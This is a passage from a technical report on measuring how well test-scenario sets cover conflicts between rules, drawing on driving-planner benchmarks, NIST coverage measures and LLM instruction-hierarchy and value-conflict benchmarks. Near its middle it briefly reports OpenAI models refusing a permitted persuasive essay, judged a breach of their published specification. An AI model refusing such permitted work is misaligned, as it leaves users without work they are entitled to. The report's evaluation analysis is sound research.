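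The planner simulates random variations of steering and acceleration, scores the resulting paths, and shifts the next round of variations towards the better ones. In tests with 12 rules, it used 1,000 variations in the first of 20 rounds and 100 in the last. On 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes, it took 0.38 seconds per plan on average. The usual alternative optimises one rule at a time and holds each result fixed while it optimises the next. This method took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3 percent of the scenarios.

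If the planner finds a path that keeps every rule, the simulated scene contains no conflict, but the planner can miss such a path. Halder and colleagues compared it with five other optimisation methods, which found better paths in 6.9 to 25.8 percent of the CommonRoad scenarios. Running more than one method therefore reduces the risk of reporting a conflict that doesn't exist. In these tests the planner planned only three seconds ahead, which is enough for a child in the road but far too short for a ten-minute wait behind a van.

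When a rulebook leaves some rules unranked, there may be several best paths. Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*, present a search method that finds a representative set of them. They report that it runs over a hundred times faster than exact methods because it accepts paths within a chosen tolerance. That tolerance can hide the difference a tester is looking for. In one of their examples, one path violates two ranked rules by 1 and 1,000,000, and another violates them by 1.001 and 1. With a tolerance of 10 percent, their method treats the two paths as equally good. An exact search is safer for checking a scenario, and it should be practical when only a few rules are active.

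### Isolating conflicts between instructions

A scenario can contain many conflicts at once if the tester can observe each result separately. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 853 tasks built on this principle. Each conflicting instruction has a numbered rank, and the model should follow the higher-ranked one. The ranks were assigned at random, so the benchmark tests whether a model obeys a stated ranking rather than whether it has learned one.

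In the 427 coding tasks, a model writes a short program while following 12 style instructions from four groups, including indentation, quotation marks and the length of variable names. Instructions conflict only within a group. For example, a model can't indent with both tabs and two spaces, but neither choice affects its quotation marks. A separate program checks each instruction, so a tester can trace each failure to one group even though a task contains almost ten conflicting pairs on average.

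The other 426 tasks use longer prompts written for 46 real agents, where nothing guarantees such separation. The researchers therefore added a screening step:

1. A language model picks out instructions that could have a meaningful opposite.
2. For one to four of these, it writes new instructions that conflict with the original and with each other.
3. It then examines each new instruction for conflicts with anything outside its group. For example, "respond in French" conflicts with "respond in English", as intended, but also with an unrelated instruction to use English headers.
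4. It also looks for instructions that make the whole task nearly impossible, such as a one-word limit on an answer that has to meet many detailed requirements.
5. If an instruction fails, the model writes one replacement. If that fails too, the researchers drop it.

The screen corresponds to the second and third checks above. Its weakness is that a language model both writes the conflicts and looks for unintended ones, so it may miss the same problem at both steps. One of the paper's examples may contain an unintended conflict that the screen missed. A user asks a coding agent to list the class names in some files. One winning instruction tells the agent to leave at least two edge cases unaddressed and mark each with a comment in the code. Another, from a different group, forbids it to show any code. The agent could obey both if it were editing files, but this user asked only for a list.

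A human reviewer examined 100 of the generated rules for scoring answers and judged 81 faithful to the instruction, 11 unclear and 8 wrong. The most common fault was in rules for conditional instructions. For example, if an instruction said to put tool calls in a certain format, the scoring rule might fail a response that made no tool call. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can score at least about 80 percent. That may be optimistic, because a model passes a task only if it satisfies every winning instruction. If a task depends on two generated scoring rules, the chance that both are faithful is about 66 percent, though many of the flawed rules would still score most responses correctly.

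The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 percent of the tasks. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 led with 60.9 percent, ahead of two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol (52.5 percent) and Claude Opus 5 (50.4 percent). Because scoring is all-or-nothing, these figures exaggerate how often models choose the wrong instruction. Each coding task has six winning style instructions, and GPT-5.4 followed all six in 67.9 percent of tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have followed about 94 percent of individual instructions. The overall score is a poor measure of any single priority, so a developer who wants to learn priorities should record the result for each conflict.

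The researchers also tried to separate conflict from general difficulty. They kept the number of winning instructions at six and added losing ones, which raised the number of conflicts per task from zero to between seven and 11. Scores fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Part of the drop may be due to the longer prompts, which grew from an average of 215 words to 288 as instructions were added.

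A single run is also weak evidence of a priority. In one version of the coding tasks, a larger number means a higher rank. Zhang and colleagues moved these numbers up or down by as much as three without changing their order, so the right answers stayed the same, but between 3.7 and 17.1 percent of tasks still switched between pass and fail. A developer should repeat each scenario with changes that don't affect the right answer before attributing the result to a priority.

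### Several pairs or one larger conflict

A scenario can contain many conflicts without containing a higher-order one. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on requests with one to six conflicts each. One request asks for an email of exactly five sentences and also at least ten. The same email must open with a set greeting and also with an apology. These are two separate pairwise conflicts, and the model must break one instruction from each.

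By contrast, the earlier limits on the number of sentences, words per sentence and total words form one conflict of order three, so the model has to break only one of them. The table, calculated for this comparison, shows how the two kinds of conflict differ.

| Conflicts in the scenario | Rules involved | Fewest rules the agent must break | Minimal ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2 | 1 | 2 |
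| Two separate pairs | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Six separate pairs | 12 | 6 | 64 |
| Five rules, any two incompatible | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| One conflict of order three | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The fourth row describes the largest groups in the longer prompts of Zhang and colleagues. Each group has one original instruction and four new ones, and consists of ten pairwise conflicts rather than a higher-order one. To confirm a conflict of order three, a developer has to show that the agent can follow any two of its rules when the third is absent.

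ConInstruct starts from 100 requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts. The researchers used GPT-4o to add six types of instruction to each request, and then to write new instructions that each contradict an existing one. Human annotators corrected the results and rejected vague conflicts, such as "150–200 words" against "brief". To create several conflicts in one request, the researchers chose conflicting pairs at random. Four of the nine types of conflict involve a required phrase, so two pairs in a request may share an instruction, and breaking it could resolve both conflicts.

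Models were good at finding conflicts when asked to look for them. The best, DeepSeek-R1, had an average F1 score, which accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms, of 91.5 percent. But without that instruction, GPT-4o answered requests containing one or two conflicts without mentioning them 97.5 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out conflicts in 45 percent of cases, usually by asking the user what to do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32 percent of requests with one or two conflicts and 64 percent of those with five or six.

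When a model asks for clarification, its response doesn't reveal which instruction it ranks higher. Asking may be the best response for the user, but the tester should record it as a separate outcome. Prompting a model to look out for conflicts makes this outcome more common, even when the request contains no conflict. With such a prompt, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96 percent of requests with one conflict and 40 percent of those with none.

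The effect of instruction order can also be mistaken for a priority. In tests of three types of conflict, models were more likely to follow whichever instruction came later. If every request in a set puts the length limit last, models will seem to rank length above everything else. The developer should present each pair in both orders and count a preference only if it appears in both.

Ability can mislead in the opposite direction. Even without conflicts, the models followed length limits less often than any other type of instruction. A model that breaks a length limit in a conflict may simply be bad at counting words, so the tester also needs the model's score on the same limit without a conflict.

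### How many pairs to cover

When each scenario isolates one pair of rules, the number of pairs to cover depends on what the developer already knows. The table assumes that the agent ranks the rules in a fixed strict order, that every pair can conflict, and that every result is correct. The figures were calculated for this report.

| | 6 rules | 19 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs needed to confirm a known order | 5 | 18 |
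| Two-way choices needed to find an unknown order, choosing each pair after seeing earlier results | at least 10 | at least 57 |
| Pairs needed to find an unknown order with a set fixed in advance | 15 | 171 |

The developer can confirm an order by testing only the pairs of neighbours in the ranking, because if P beats V and V beats S, then P must also rank above S. All five of these pairs are needed. Swapping two neighbours changes no other comparison, so a car with those two rules in the wrong order would pass the rest of the test.

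By the same argument, the requirement to cover every pair makes most sense for a set of scenarios that developers prepare before they know the agent's ranking and don't extend afterwards. Such a set needs every pair because any two rules could turn out to be neighbours in the ranking, and then only a direct comparison shows which comes first.

A car without a fixed order of priorities can pass the five-pair test and still get another pair wrong. It might put P above V, V above S and so on down to G, yet put G above P when those two conflict. The remaining pairs are redundant if the car is consistent, but testing them is the only way to check its consistency.

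People who judge scenarios often disagree, so a set for learning priorities produces proportions instead of a clean order. A standard way to analyse them is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each rule a positive strength *p* and sets

probability that people keep A rather than B = *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B))

Suppose people keep S over G in 70 percent of judgments and V over S in 80 percent. If G has a strength of 3, then S has 7 and V has 28. The model predicts that people will keep V over G in 28 of 31 judgments, or about 90 percent, even though nobody has compared those two. Testing V against G shows whether the prediction holds.

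The results form a graph with an arrow from A to B whenever someone kept A at the expense of B. The model's strengths have a single finite solution, apart from their common scale, only if this graph is strongly connected, meaning that arrows lead from every rule to every other, directly or through other rules. If everyone always protects the pedestrian, no arrow leads to P. Raising the strength of P then always improves the fit, so the estimate grows without limit.

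Covering five neighbouring pairs is therefore enough only if each produces judgments in both directions. Unanimous answers are likely for rules about safety, and more scenarios of the same kind may not change them. The developer can put P in a tier above the rest and fit the model to the other rules, or penalise very large strengths so that P gets a finite value. With the second method, the penalty largely determines how far P is above the others.

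If priorities change with context, the developer has to compare each pair in each context. In the van example, S should give way to G when the oncoming lane is empty but not when it is busy. The three context factors used earlier (traffic, road surface and time of day) have two levels each, which gives eight contexts, so the car's 11 pairs need 88 scenarios. If only the oncoming traffic can change the ranking, 22 scenarios are enough. The judgments also have to connect the rules separately in each context, because a comparison made on an empty road may not hold on a busy one.

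### What pairs alone cannot show

Four of the car's 15 pairs of rules, including S and C, never conflict on their own, but their order can matter when a third rule is involved. In the conflict C–S–G, a strictly ranked car breaks whichever rule ranks lowest. Pulling out over the line shows that S ranks below C, and squeezing past the cyclist shows the reverse. If the car stays behind the cyclist and arrives late, G ranks lowest and the order of S and C remains unknown. A car that follows the baseline ranking of Chang and colleagues, which puts progress near the bottom, would stay behind.

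The third rule should therefore outrank the two that the tester wants to compare. Suppose a child runs out too close for the car to stop. The car can swerve over the line on one side or pass too close to a cyclist on the other. A car that protects the child has to break either S or C, and its choice shows which one it ranks lower.

This affects even the simple task of confirming a known order. Suppose the designer ranks the rules P, V, S, C, L, G from highest to lowest. Two of the five neighbouring pairs, S–C and C–L, cannot conflict on their own. The scene with the child reveals the order of the first pair. For the second, a lorry with failed brakes could gain on the car, which can escape either by speeding or by pulling over too close to a cyclist. Five scenarios are still enough, but two of them must involve three rules.

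Pairwise scenarios also don't show whether two lower-ranked rules together can outweigh a higher-ranked one. If pairwise tests have shown that the car ranks G above S and above L individually, we can test this by combining the van and the late start in the earlier scene. The car can then either break G alone or keep G and break both S and L.

A car with a strict priority breaks S and L, because no number of lesser violations outweighs breaking G. A car with additive weights compares totals. If we invent weights of 5 for G and 3 each for S and L, breaking both lesser rules totals 6, so the car breaks G and arrives late. The two cars behave identically when the van or the late start occurs alone.

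This test combines two pairwise conflicts, S–G and L–G, that share the rule G, so it involves three rules but isn't a conflict of order three. In C–S–G, breaking one rule is always enough, so the car never has to choose between breaking one rule and breaking two others. A test set can therefore cover every pair and every triple on the list without including this choice. The 11 pairs form at most 33 combinations in which one rule conflicts with two others. Only those where the shared rule outranks both others are useful here.

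Testing a pair of rules at several severities can also reveal additive weights, since a long enough delay then outweighs crossing the line. But a designer can produce the same reversal with strict priorities by splitting G into two rules, as described earlier. Combining violations of two lesser rules, each at a severity already tested, avoids this ambiguity.

Additive weights sometimes rank paths exactly as a strict order does. Halder and colleagues calculate the combined scores in their table with weights of 32 for collisions, 4 for progress and 1 for lane keeping. The lane-keeping penalty can't exceed 3, so it never outweighs one step of progress. The progress penalty can't exceed 6, so progress and lane keeping together add at most 27 (6 × 4 + 3), less than the 32 for a collision. The researchers prove that weights chosen this way always produce the same ranking as the strict order, so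 no driving test could tell the two apart. A tester can still find out whether lesser rules together outweigh a greater one within the range of violations the car may commit.

When a rulebook leaves rules unranked, some choices have no right answer. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues give an example with one top rule and two lower rules that are unranked against each other. A path with violation scores of 1, 3 and 4, listed with the top rule first, is better than one with 2, 4 and 1 because it violates the top rule less. If the first path scores 2, 3 and 4 instead, neither is better, because they tie on the top rule and each does better on one of the lower rules. A developer should not use a scenario with this second pair of paths to score a car.

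The coding tasks of Zhang and colleagues could provide a similar test for language models. One style instruction requires single-letter variable names, another requires at least three characters, and a third requires at least five. If the first ranks highest, a model that follows the ranking uses single-letter names and breaks the other two instructions. A model that only tries to satisfy as many instructions as possible uses names of at least five characters and breaks the first. The prompt could encourage that mistake, because the instruction to follow as many instructions as possible comes before the explanation of how to resolve conflicts.

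## Measuring the coverage of an existing scenario set

A developer who builds scenarios from a covering array knows the set's coverage in advance. Many sets instead come from accident reports, prompts to a language model or the hunches of experienced testers, and their coverage has to be measured afterwards. Software testers have the same problem with old test suites. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, 2013) defines a family of coverage measures, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a free tool that calculates them.

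### The NIST measures

Their example is a set of four tests of four yes/no variables: 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. If the variables stand for rain, darkness, oncoming traffic and a school zone, in that order, then 0110 is a dry night with oncoming traffic, outside a school zone.

The four variables form six pairs. Each pair has four configurations, such as rain by day or rain at night, which makes 24 in all.

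| Pair of variables | Configurations present | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and darkness | 3 of 4 | rain at night |
| Rain and traffic | 3 of 4 | rain with traffic |
| Rain and school zone | 3 of 4 | rain outside a school zone |
| Darkness and traffic | 2 of 4 | traffic by day, night without traffic |
| Darkness and school zone | 4 of 4 | none |
| Traffic and school zone | 4 of 4 | none |

Four measures summarise such a table. They work for groups of any size *t*, and impossible configurations don't count.

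| Measure | Formula | Result for pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Total coverage | configurations present ÷ configurations possible | 19 ÷ 24 = 79% |
| Simple coverage | groups with every configuration ÷ all groups | 2 ÷ 6 = 33% |
| Minimum coverage | lowest share of configurations present in any group | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% |
| (*p*, *t*)-completeness | groups with at least a share *p* of their configurations ÷ all groups | 5 ÷ 6 = 83% for *p* = 0.75 |

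Total coverage is the t-way coverage defined earlier. A developer could truthfully report 79 percent total coverage for pairs in this set, even though four of the six pairs of variables are missing at least one configuration. For groups of three variables, only 15 of 32 configurations appear (47 percent), and no group is complete.

Kuhn and colleagues also give a lower limit for total coverage *S*, based on simple coverage Φ and minimum coverage *M*:

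*S* ≥ Φ + *M* − Φ*M*

In the example, the limit is 67 percent. The formula is useful when a publisher reports only Φ and *M*, but it is reliable only if all the variables have the same number of levels. Suppose two variables have six levels each and a third has two. If half of the 36 configurations of the two larger variables are missing and all configurations of the other pairs are present, the formula gives a minimum of 83 percent, but total coverage is 70 percent (42 of 60 configurations).

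NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Tool User Guide* (2012) fills the gaps in the example with three more tests, 1101, 1011 and 1010, but two are enough. The test 1101 covers rain at night and night without traffic, and 1010 covers the other three missing configurations. The developer writes only these two new tests and ends up with a set of six, one more than a covering array built from scratch would need.

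The measures originated in an audit of spacecraft software, which Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a NIST page. Engineers had written 7,489 tests for a system with 82 variables, using their own judgment about normal operation and likely faults. The tests included every configuration of values for 82 percent of the pairs of variables. But 82 variables form 3,321 pairs, so about 600 pairs were missing at least one configuration. A pairwise covering array for the same variables needs at least 36 tests, and probably not many more, because the two variables with the most values have six each.

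A scenario set can also have high total coverage without containing any conflicts between rules. A common strategy called base choice starts from a default test and changes one variable at a time. For yes/no variables, this gives 75 percent total two-way coverage, however many variables there are. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of five programs with 128 planted faults in which base choice found as many faults as larger pairwise sets. But if the variables are rules and no rule is active by default, base choice never produces a scenario in which two rules are active together.

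### The same measures for conflicts

The measures below apply NIST's approach to conflicts. They are adaptations, not published measures, and all have the same form:

coverage = entries that at least one scenario contains ÷ entries that can occur

An entry in the list may be a pair of rules, a pair at particular severities, a pair in a particular context, or a triple. For the example car, the list holds 11 pairs and one triple, C–S–G. With the levels used earlier, the pairs give 44 pair-by-severity cells and at most 66 pair-by-context cells.

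For each measure, the developer can count intended or realised coverage. Intended coverage comes from the design, so a scenario labelled "S–G, long wait, empty lane" fills those cells. Realised coverage counts only what a check confirms, for example with the planner runs described earlier. Like the NIST measures, intended coverage has the advantage that it can be calculated from a table of tests, without running the system. Realised coverage takes more work, because a table of labels cannot show whether the car had a way out.

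The following figures are invented. A developer has 40 labelled scenarios for the car and has found that 60 of the 66 pair-by-context cells are possible.

| Entries | Possible | Intended | Realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 11 | 11 (100%) | 9 (82%) |
| Pair-by-severity cells | 44 | 33 (75%) | 22 (50%) |
| Pair-by-context cells | 60 | 48 (80%) | 36 (60%) |
| Triples | 1 | 1 (100%) | 0 (0%) |

The check removed two pairs completely. In every V–L scenario, the car could change lanes and let the runaway lorry pass, and in every P–C scenario, it could stop before it reached the child. In the scenario for C–S–G, the lane was wide enough for the car to pass the cyclist at the full distance.

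NIST's other measures show how evenly the developer has covered the pairs. Suppose the 22 realised cells are distributed so that three pairs have all four severity cells, four have two and two have one. Simple coverage is then 3 of 11, or 27 percent, and minimum coverage is zero because the two pairs that dropped out have no realised cells.

A scenario that doesn't contain the conflict it is labelled with may still contain another. For example, if a van scene has no gap in the traffic, the developer can count it towards V–G instead of S–G. If a scenario turns out to contain a pair that the developer had ruled out, the developer has to add that pair to the list, which increases the denominator. NIST's tool helps with the equivalent problem in software by listing the combinations that the constraints exclude and marking any that appear in the tests.

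For a large set, checking every scenario may cost too much, and the developer has to work from a sample. If a share *q* of the sampled scenarios contain their intended conflict, and each cell has *k* scenarios, the expected share of intended cells that hold up is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With *q* = 0.8, the formula gives 80 percent for one scenario per cell and 96 percent for two. It holds only if scenarios fail independently, and they often don't, because one bad template can spoil every scenario for a pair.

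Realised coverage also depends on the exact formula for each rule. Chang and colleagues compared two versions of the rule about the correct side of the road. Their usual version requires the whole car to stay on its side, and the alternative requires only its centre to. Switching versions changed the rulebook's preference for 69 pairs of paths, and the rule that decided the preference changed 171 times. In the van example, the alternative would remove a conflict. A car 1.8 metres wide that is 0.6 metres over the line still has its centre on the correct side, so it could pass the narrower van without violating S. An auditor therefore has to settle the rule definitions before measuring coverage.

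### Violated combinations in driving tests

ScenicRules, the benchmark by Chang and colleagues, has two kinds of scenario. For the common ones, the researchers gave each scene a short code that records the car's manoeuvre and the starting position and manoeuvre of every other road user. Two other vehicles allow 1,616 distinct codes, and adding a pedestrian raises the number to 3,232. From each group, they selected 100 scenes by repeatedly adding the one that differed most from those already chosen, measured by the number of code entries that don't match.

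The 100 scenes with a pedestrian make up 3.1 percent of the possible codes. But they include every manoeuvre, every position of another vehicle and every combination of the two, so the researchers report 100 percent coverage of each. Each of the 3,132 omitted scenes differs from its nearest selected scene in at most two of the seven entries.

Changing two entries is enough to create or remove a conflict. For example, a vehicle that starts in the opposing lane instead of behind the car may block the only way round an obstacle.

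The second kind consists of 27 near-accident scenarios based on collision reports that California collects from operators of self-driving cars. A language model turned a summary of each report into a program for the simulator, and the researchers made small corrections where needed.

They tested two driving agents, a rule-based planner that follows a given path and a policy trained by trial and error with the PPO algorithm. They ran each scenario 30 times per agent, with a search program varying the speeds and distances to provoke violations. The error value in the table is a weighted sum of the violated rules, where a rule that outranks *m* others has weight 2ᵐ. The sum is rescaled so that 1 means the agent violated every rule.

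| Scenarios | Agent | Average error value | Runs with a violation | Distinct combinations of violated rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | rule-based | 0.127 | 76.6% | 168 |
| | PPO | 0.134 | 96.9% | 205 |
| Common, with pedestrians | rule-based | 0.124 | 86.4% | 291 |
| | PPO | 0.161 | 97.7% | 350 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | rule-based | 0.470 | 99.3% | 144 |
| | PPO | 0.252 | 96.5% | 100 |
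| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | rule-based | 0.265 | 98.0% | 32 |
| | PPO | 0.105 | 92.7% | 40 |

Near-accident scenarios produced a higher average error than common ones in three of the four comparisons, and the error was almost four times as high for the rule-based planner with vehicles only. The exception was the PPO policy in scenes with pedestrians or cyclists, which averaged 0.161 in common scenarios and 0.105 in near-accident ones. There were only 27 near-accident scenarios in total, so a few easy ones could cause such a reversal. The label also describes what happened to another car, and a scene that led to a collision for one driver can be manageable for another. A developer who wants severe cases should therefore measure their severity instead of inferring it from their source.

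The numbers of distinct combinations are not comparable between common and near-accident scenarios, because an agent had 3,000 runs to produce new combinations in each group of common scenarios but only 810 in all the near-accident scenarios together.

Even the highest count, 350, is a count of combinations of violated rules, not of rule conflicts. Chang and colleagues show two runs of one scenario, in which the car drives straight across a junction while an oncoming vehicle turns left. In one run the car fails to yield and hits the vehicle, violating the rules on collisions, clearance ahead and time to collision. In the other it swerves to avoid the vehicle and violates the rules on the drivable area, the correct side of the road and lane keeping. These runs add two combinations to the count.

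The three rules in the first combination don't conflict here. A car that stops in time satisfies all of them, and one that hits the vehicle in front almost inevitably violates all of them. When two rules do conflict, a competent driver violates one and keeps the other, so the pair may not appear among the violated combinations. If the junction contains a conflict, it is probably between avoiding the collision and staying on the correct side, two rules that the car violated in separate runs. Even those two may not conflict, because the car might have been able to brake.

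The hundreds of combinations are better evidence that the scenarios provoke many kinds of failure than that there are trade-offs among rules, as Chang and colleagues interpret them. The PPO policy violated all 19 rules at least once, and the reported percentages imply that the rule-based planner violated all but one. A researcher could find the conflicts by replaying each run with the other road users' movements fixed and using a planner to search for minimal conflicts, as described earlier. This is feasible because the benchmark is public, but until someone does it, nobody knows how many of the 171 pairs the scenarios cover.

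### A random sample of value pairs

The scenario set in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (October 2025) does start from pairs of values. The researchers drew 150,000 of the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs at random, which is at most 2.7 percent coverage. The earlier estimate of 5.5 percent assumed that each of 300,000 scenarios had its own pair. For every pair, a language model wrote a neutral user query and two variants in which the user leans heavily towards one of the values, so framing is a context factor with three levels. Of the 450,000 possible queries, just over 410,000 remained after the researchers removed refusals and incomplete results.

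A coverage of 2.7 percent is better than it sounds, because many of the 3,307 values are similar. The researchers also used a coarser level of the same taxonomy, with 26 categories that form only 325 pairs. If the values were spread evenly among the categories, the sample would contain more than 400 pairs of values for each pair of categories. The sample probably covers every pair of categories, though the researchers used the categories to classify responses and did not report this coverage. An auditor should therefore state how finely the list divides the values.

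A random sample can also show how common a problem is across all pairs, which a hand-picked set cannot, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular pair is present. The losses here were also not random, because the models that wrote the queries refused many requests on dangerous subjects. The set therefore contains too few scenarios with real biological or chemical risks, which are among the cases a developer would most want to include.

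The researchers then searched for queries on which models disagree. For each query, a language model outlined a range of possible answers for each of the two values, from strongly opposing it (0) to strongly favouring it (6). Each of 12 models answered the query, and a second step matched its answer to a point on both scales. The disagreement score is

*D* = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value, across the models' scores

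The filter keeps a query if *D* is at least 1.5. For example, if six models score 6 on a value and six score 3, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5. After near-duplicates were removed, 43,960 queries passed the filter for all 12 models and 26,295 passed for the five OpenAI models alone.

A filter like this is useful for finding unclear instructions, but it is a poor coverage criterion. If all the models give the same answer, *D* is zero and the filter drops the query, even if every answer is wrong. A set chosen only for disagreement would omit one case the researchers describe, in which the OpenAI models all refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines cause more harm than good. The researchers consider this a violation of OpenAI's published specification, which tells models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion.

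To connect disagreement with rules, the researchers checked the OpenAI models' responses against that specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated every response, and a response failed if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives results for 1,000 queries from each source.

| Source of queries | All five models passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
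|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Disagreement among OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Queries on which all five models failed are the closest examples of rule conflicts in these data, because no tested response satisfied the whole specification. The judges accepted at least one response to each of the other 98.9 percent of random queries. If the judges were right, a model could follow every rule in the specification on those queries, even if the two values conflicted. Only the remaining 4,500 or so of the 410,000 queries could then contain a conflict between rules, and some of those may not, since five failures don't prove that an acceptable response is impossible.

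This estimate is less reliable because the judges often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the queries with the most disagreement between OpenAI models, all five models failed in 9.7 percent of cases by majority vote. When one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure, the figure rose to 49.4 percent, so the number of apparent conflicts changes by a factor of about five depending on the voting rule.

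The results are also dated, because all 12 models came out between March 2024 and July 2025 and the specification was the April 2025 version. The five OpenAI models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3 and o4-mini. The other seven were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and five Claude models from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 4 Opus. The queries remain usable with newer models, but anyone who wants a set based on disagreement has to run the filter again.

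### Pairs chosen from theory

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, chose their pairs from a theory. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and opposed values on opposite sides. Ten values form 45 pairs, and the researchers kept 12 from opposite sides:

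- power and achievement, each against universalism (concern for all people and nature) and benevolence (concern for people close to oneself)
- self-direction and stimulation, each against security, conformity and tradition
- hedonism against conformity and tradition.

For each pair they wrote three templates, one each from public, professional and personal life. In one, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse, and stopping to help means losing the record. The researchers used GPT-4o to turn the 36 templates into 1,440 questions, or eight versions of each template, each worded five ways. In some versions, the model is asked neutrally what the people involved should do. In others, it is given a role, told to choose immediately in an emergency, or invited to praise or criticise one of the values. The researchers tested ten models with this method, CFProbe, including GPT-5.6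 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

GPT-4o also rated how much each response resembled that of a person who holds a given value, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers adjusted these ratings for each model's average and compared the models' priorities across versions:

- **Questionnaire and concrete conflicts.** Compared with a standard questionnaire about values in general, tradition and benevolence rose in all ten models when they faced concrete conflicts, by an average of 0.78 and 0.64. Conformity fell by 0.99 on average, and power by 0.38, each in nine models.
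- **Assigned roles.** A role that favoured a value raised its rating above the neutral version, and a role that favoured the opposing value lowered it, in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. Four of the others were ties and three were small reversals.
- **Emergency.** Security rose in all ten models when they had to choose at once, by an average of 0.58, and hedonism fell in all ten, by 0.47. Tradition fell in nine, by 0.54, which undid much of its earlier rise.
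- **Invited criticism.** When asked about the harms of a value, all ten models still gave self-direction and universalism a neutral or favourable assessment on average. They turned against six other values, including achievement and tradition.

These results support counting coverage by context. A set with only neutral questions would overstate how highly the model ranks tradition in emergencies, and a set with only emergencies would overstate how highly it ranks security in ordinary cases. However, the emergency prompt warns of "total systemic failure", which may make security more relevant instead of changing how the model ranks it. In a test on one model, Qwen3-Max, a milder prompt without this warning produced shifts across the ten values that had a correlation of 0.74 with those from the standard prompt. The warning therefore probably explains only part of the effect.

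CFProbe is designed to cover all 36 combinations of its 12 chosen pairs and the areas of life, but those 12 are only 27 percent of the 45 possible pairs. Whether this lower figure matters depends on how many of the other 33 pairs can conflict. The theory can't settle that alone, because it describes which motives usually oppose each other, and a conflict also depends on the situation. Benevolence and universalism are neighbours on the circle, yet a manager who must choose between hiring a struggling friend and treating all applicants equally cannot satisfy both. The researchers excluded hedonism against security because they think hedonism's main tensions are with other motives, but a motorcyclist who enjoys riding without a helmet plausibly faces a conflict between the two.

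The choice also splits the values into two groups with no conflicts between them. Power, achievement, universalism and benevolence conflict only with one another, as do the remaining six, so no chain of the model's choices connects security with universalism. The paper still ranks all ten values for GPT-5.2, with security first and universalism second. The paper bases this order on GPT-4o's ratings of responses to different dilemmas, none of which made GPT-5.2 give up one of these two values for the other. Adding a pair such as security against universalism would link the groups, provided that the model favored each value in some of the new dilemmas.

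Realised coverage is also unknown here. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, and that the five wordings of a question differed enough. Neither check shows that a question forces a choice between the two values. The neutral version leaves room for compromise, and GPT-4o rated only the two intended values, so a third value could decide a case unnoticed. Some questions may not make sense. The athlete template's options include "the Olympic marathon" for the event and "a competitor trapped in a crevasse" for the incident, and a program that filled the blanks independently would sometimes combine the two.

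### The three sets compared

The table applies the same measures to all three sets, using figures calculated from the published numbers. Where a set has no list of feasible pairs, the denominator is all pairs, which understates coverage if many of them cannot conflict. The context factor for the random sample of values is framing, and for CFProbe it is area of life. To fill the remaining gaps, the publishers would need to record which rules or values conflict in each scenario, how severely, in what context, and whether a check confirmed the conflict.

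| Measure | ScenicRules | *Stress-Testing Model Specs* | CFProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or values | 19 rules | 3,307 values | 10 values |
| Possible pairs | 171 | 5,466,471 | 45 |
| Feasible pairs | not determined | not determined | 12 assumed from theory |
| Pairs, intended | no pairs specified | at most 2.7% | 27% of all pairs, 100% of the 12 |
| Pairs, realised | cannot be computed | cannot be computed | cannot be computed |
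| Pair-by-severity cells, intended and realised | cannot be computed | cannot be computed | cannot be computed |
| Pair-by-context cells, intended | cannot be computed (100% of manoeuvres and positions) | about 2.5% | 27% of all cells, 100% for the 12 pairs |
| Pair-by-context cells, realised | cannot be computed | cannot be computed | cannot be computed |
| Triples, intended | none specified, out of 969 | none, out of about 6 billion | none, out of 120 |
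| Triples, realised | cannot be computed | cannot be computed | cannot be computed |

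## Weighting conflicts by what happens in use and deciding when to stop

The coverage measures so far count every pair of rules equally, but a car may meet a badly parked van every day and never meet a lorry with failed brakes. In an invented example, a fleet of cars with the six rules has logged 200 conflicts in ordinary traffic.

| Pair | Occurrences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| S–G | 120 | 60% |
| C–G | 40 | 20% |
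| P–G | 20 | 10% |
| L–G | 10 | 5% |
| The other seven pairs | 10 in all | 5% |

A scenario set that misses only S–G and C–G covers nine of the 11 pairs, or 82 percent, but those nine pairs account for just 40 of the 200 conflicts the cars met, or 20 percent. A set containing only S–G and C–G covers 18 percent of the pairs and 80 percent of the conflicts.

Weighted coverage takes this difference into account:

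weighted coverage = total weight of the conflicts in the set ÷ total weight of all feasible conflicts

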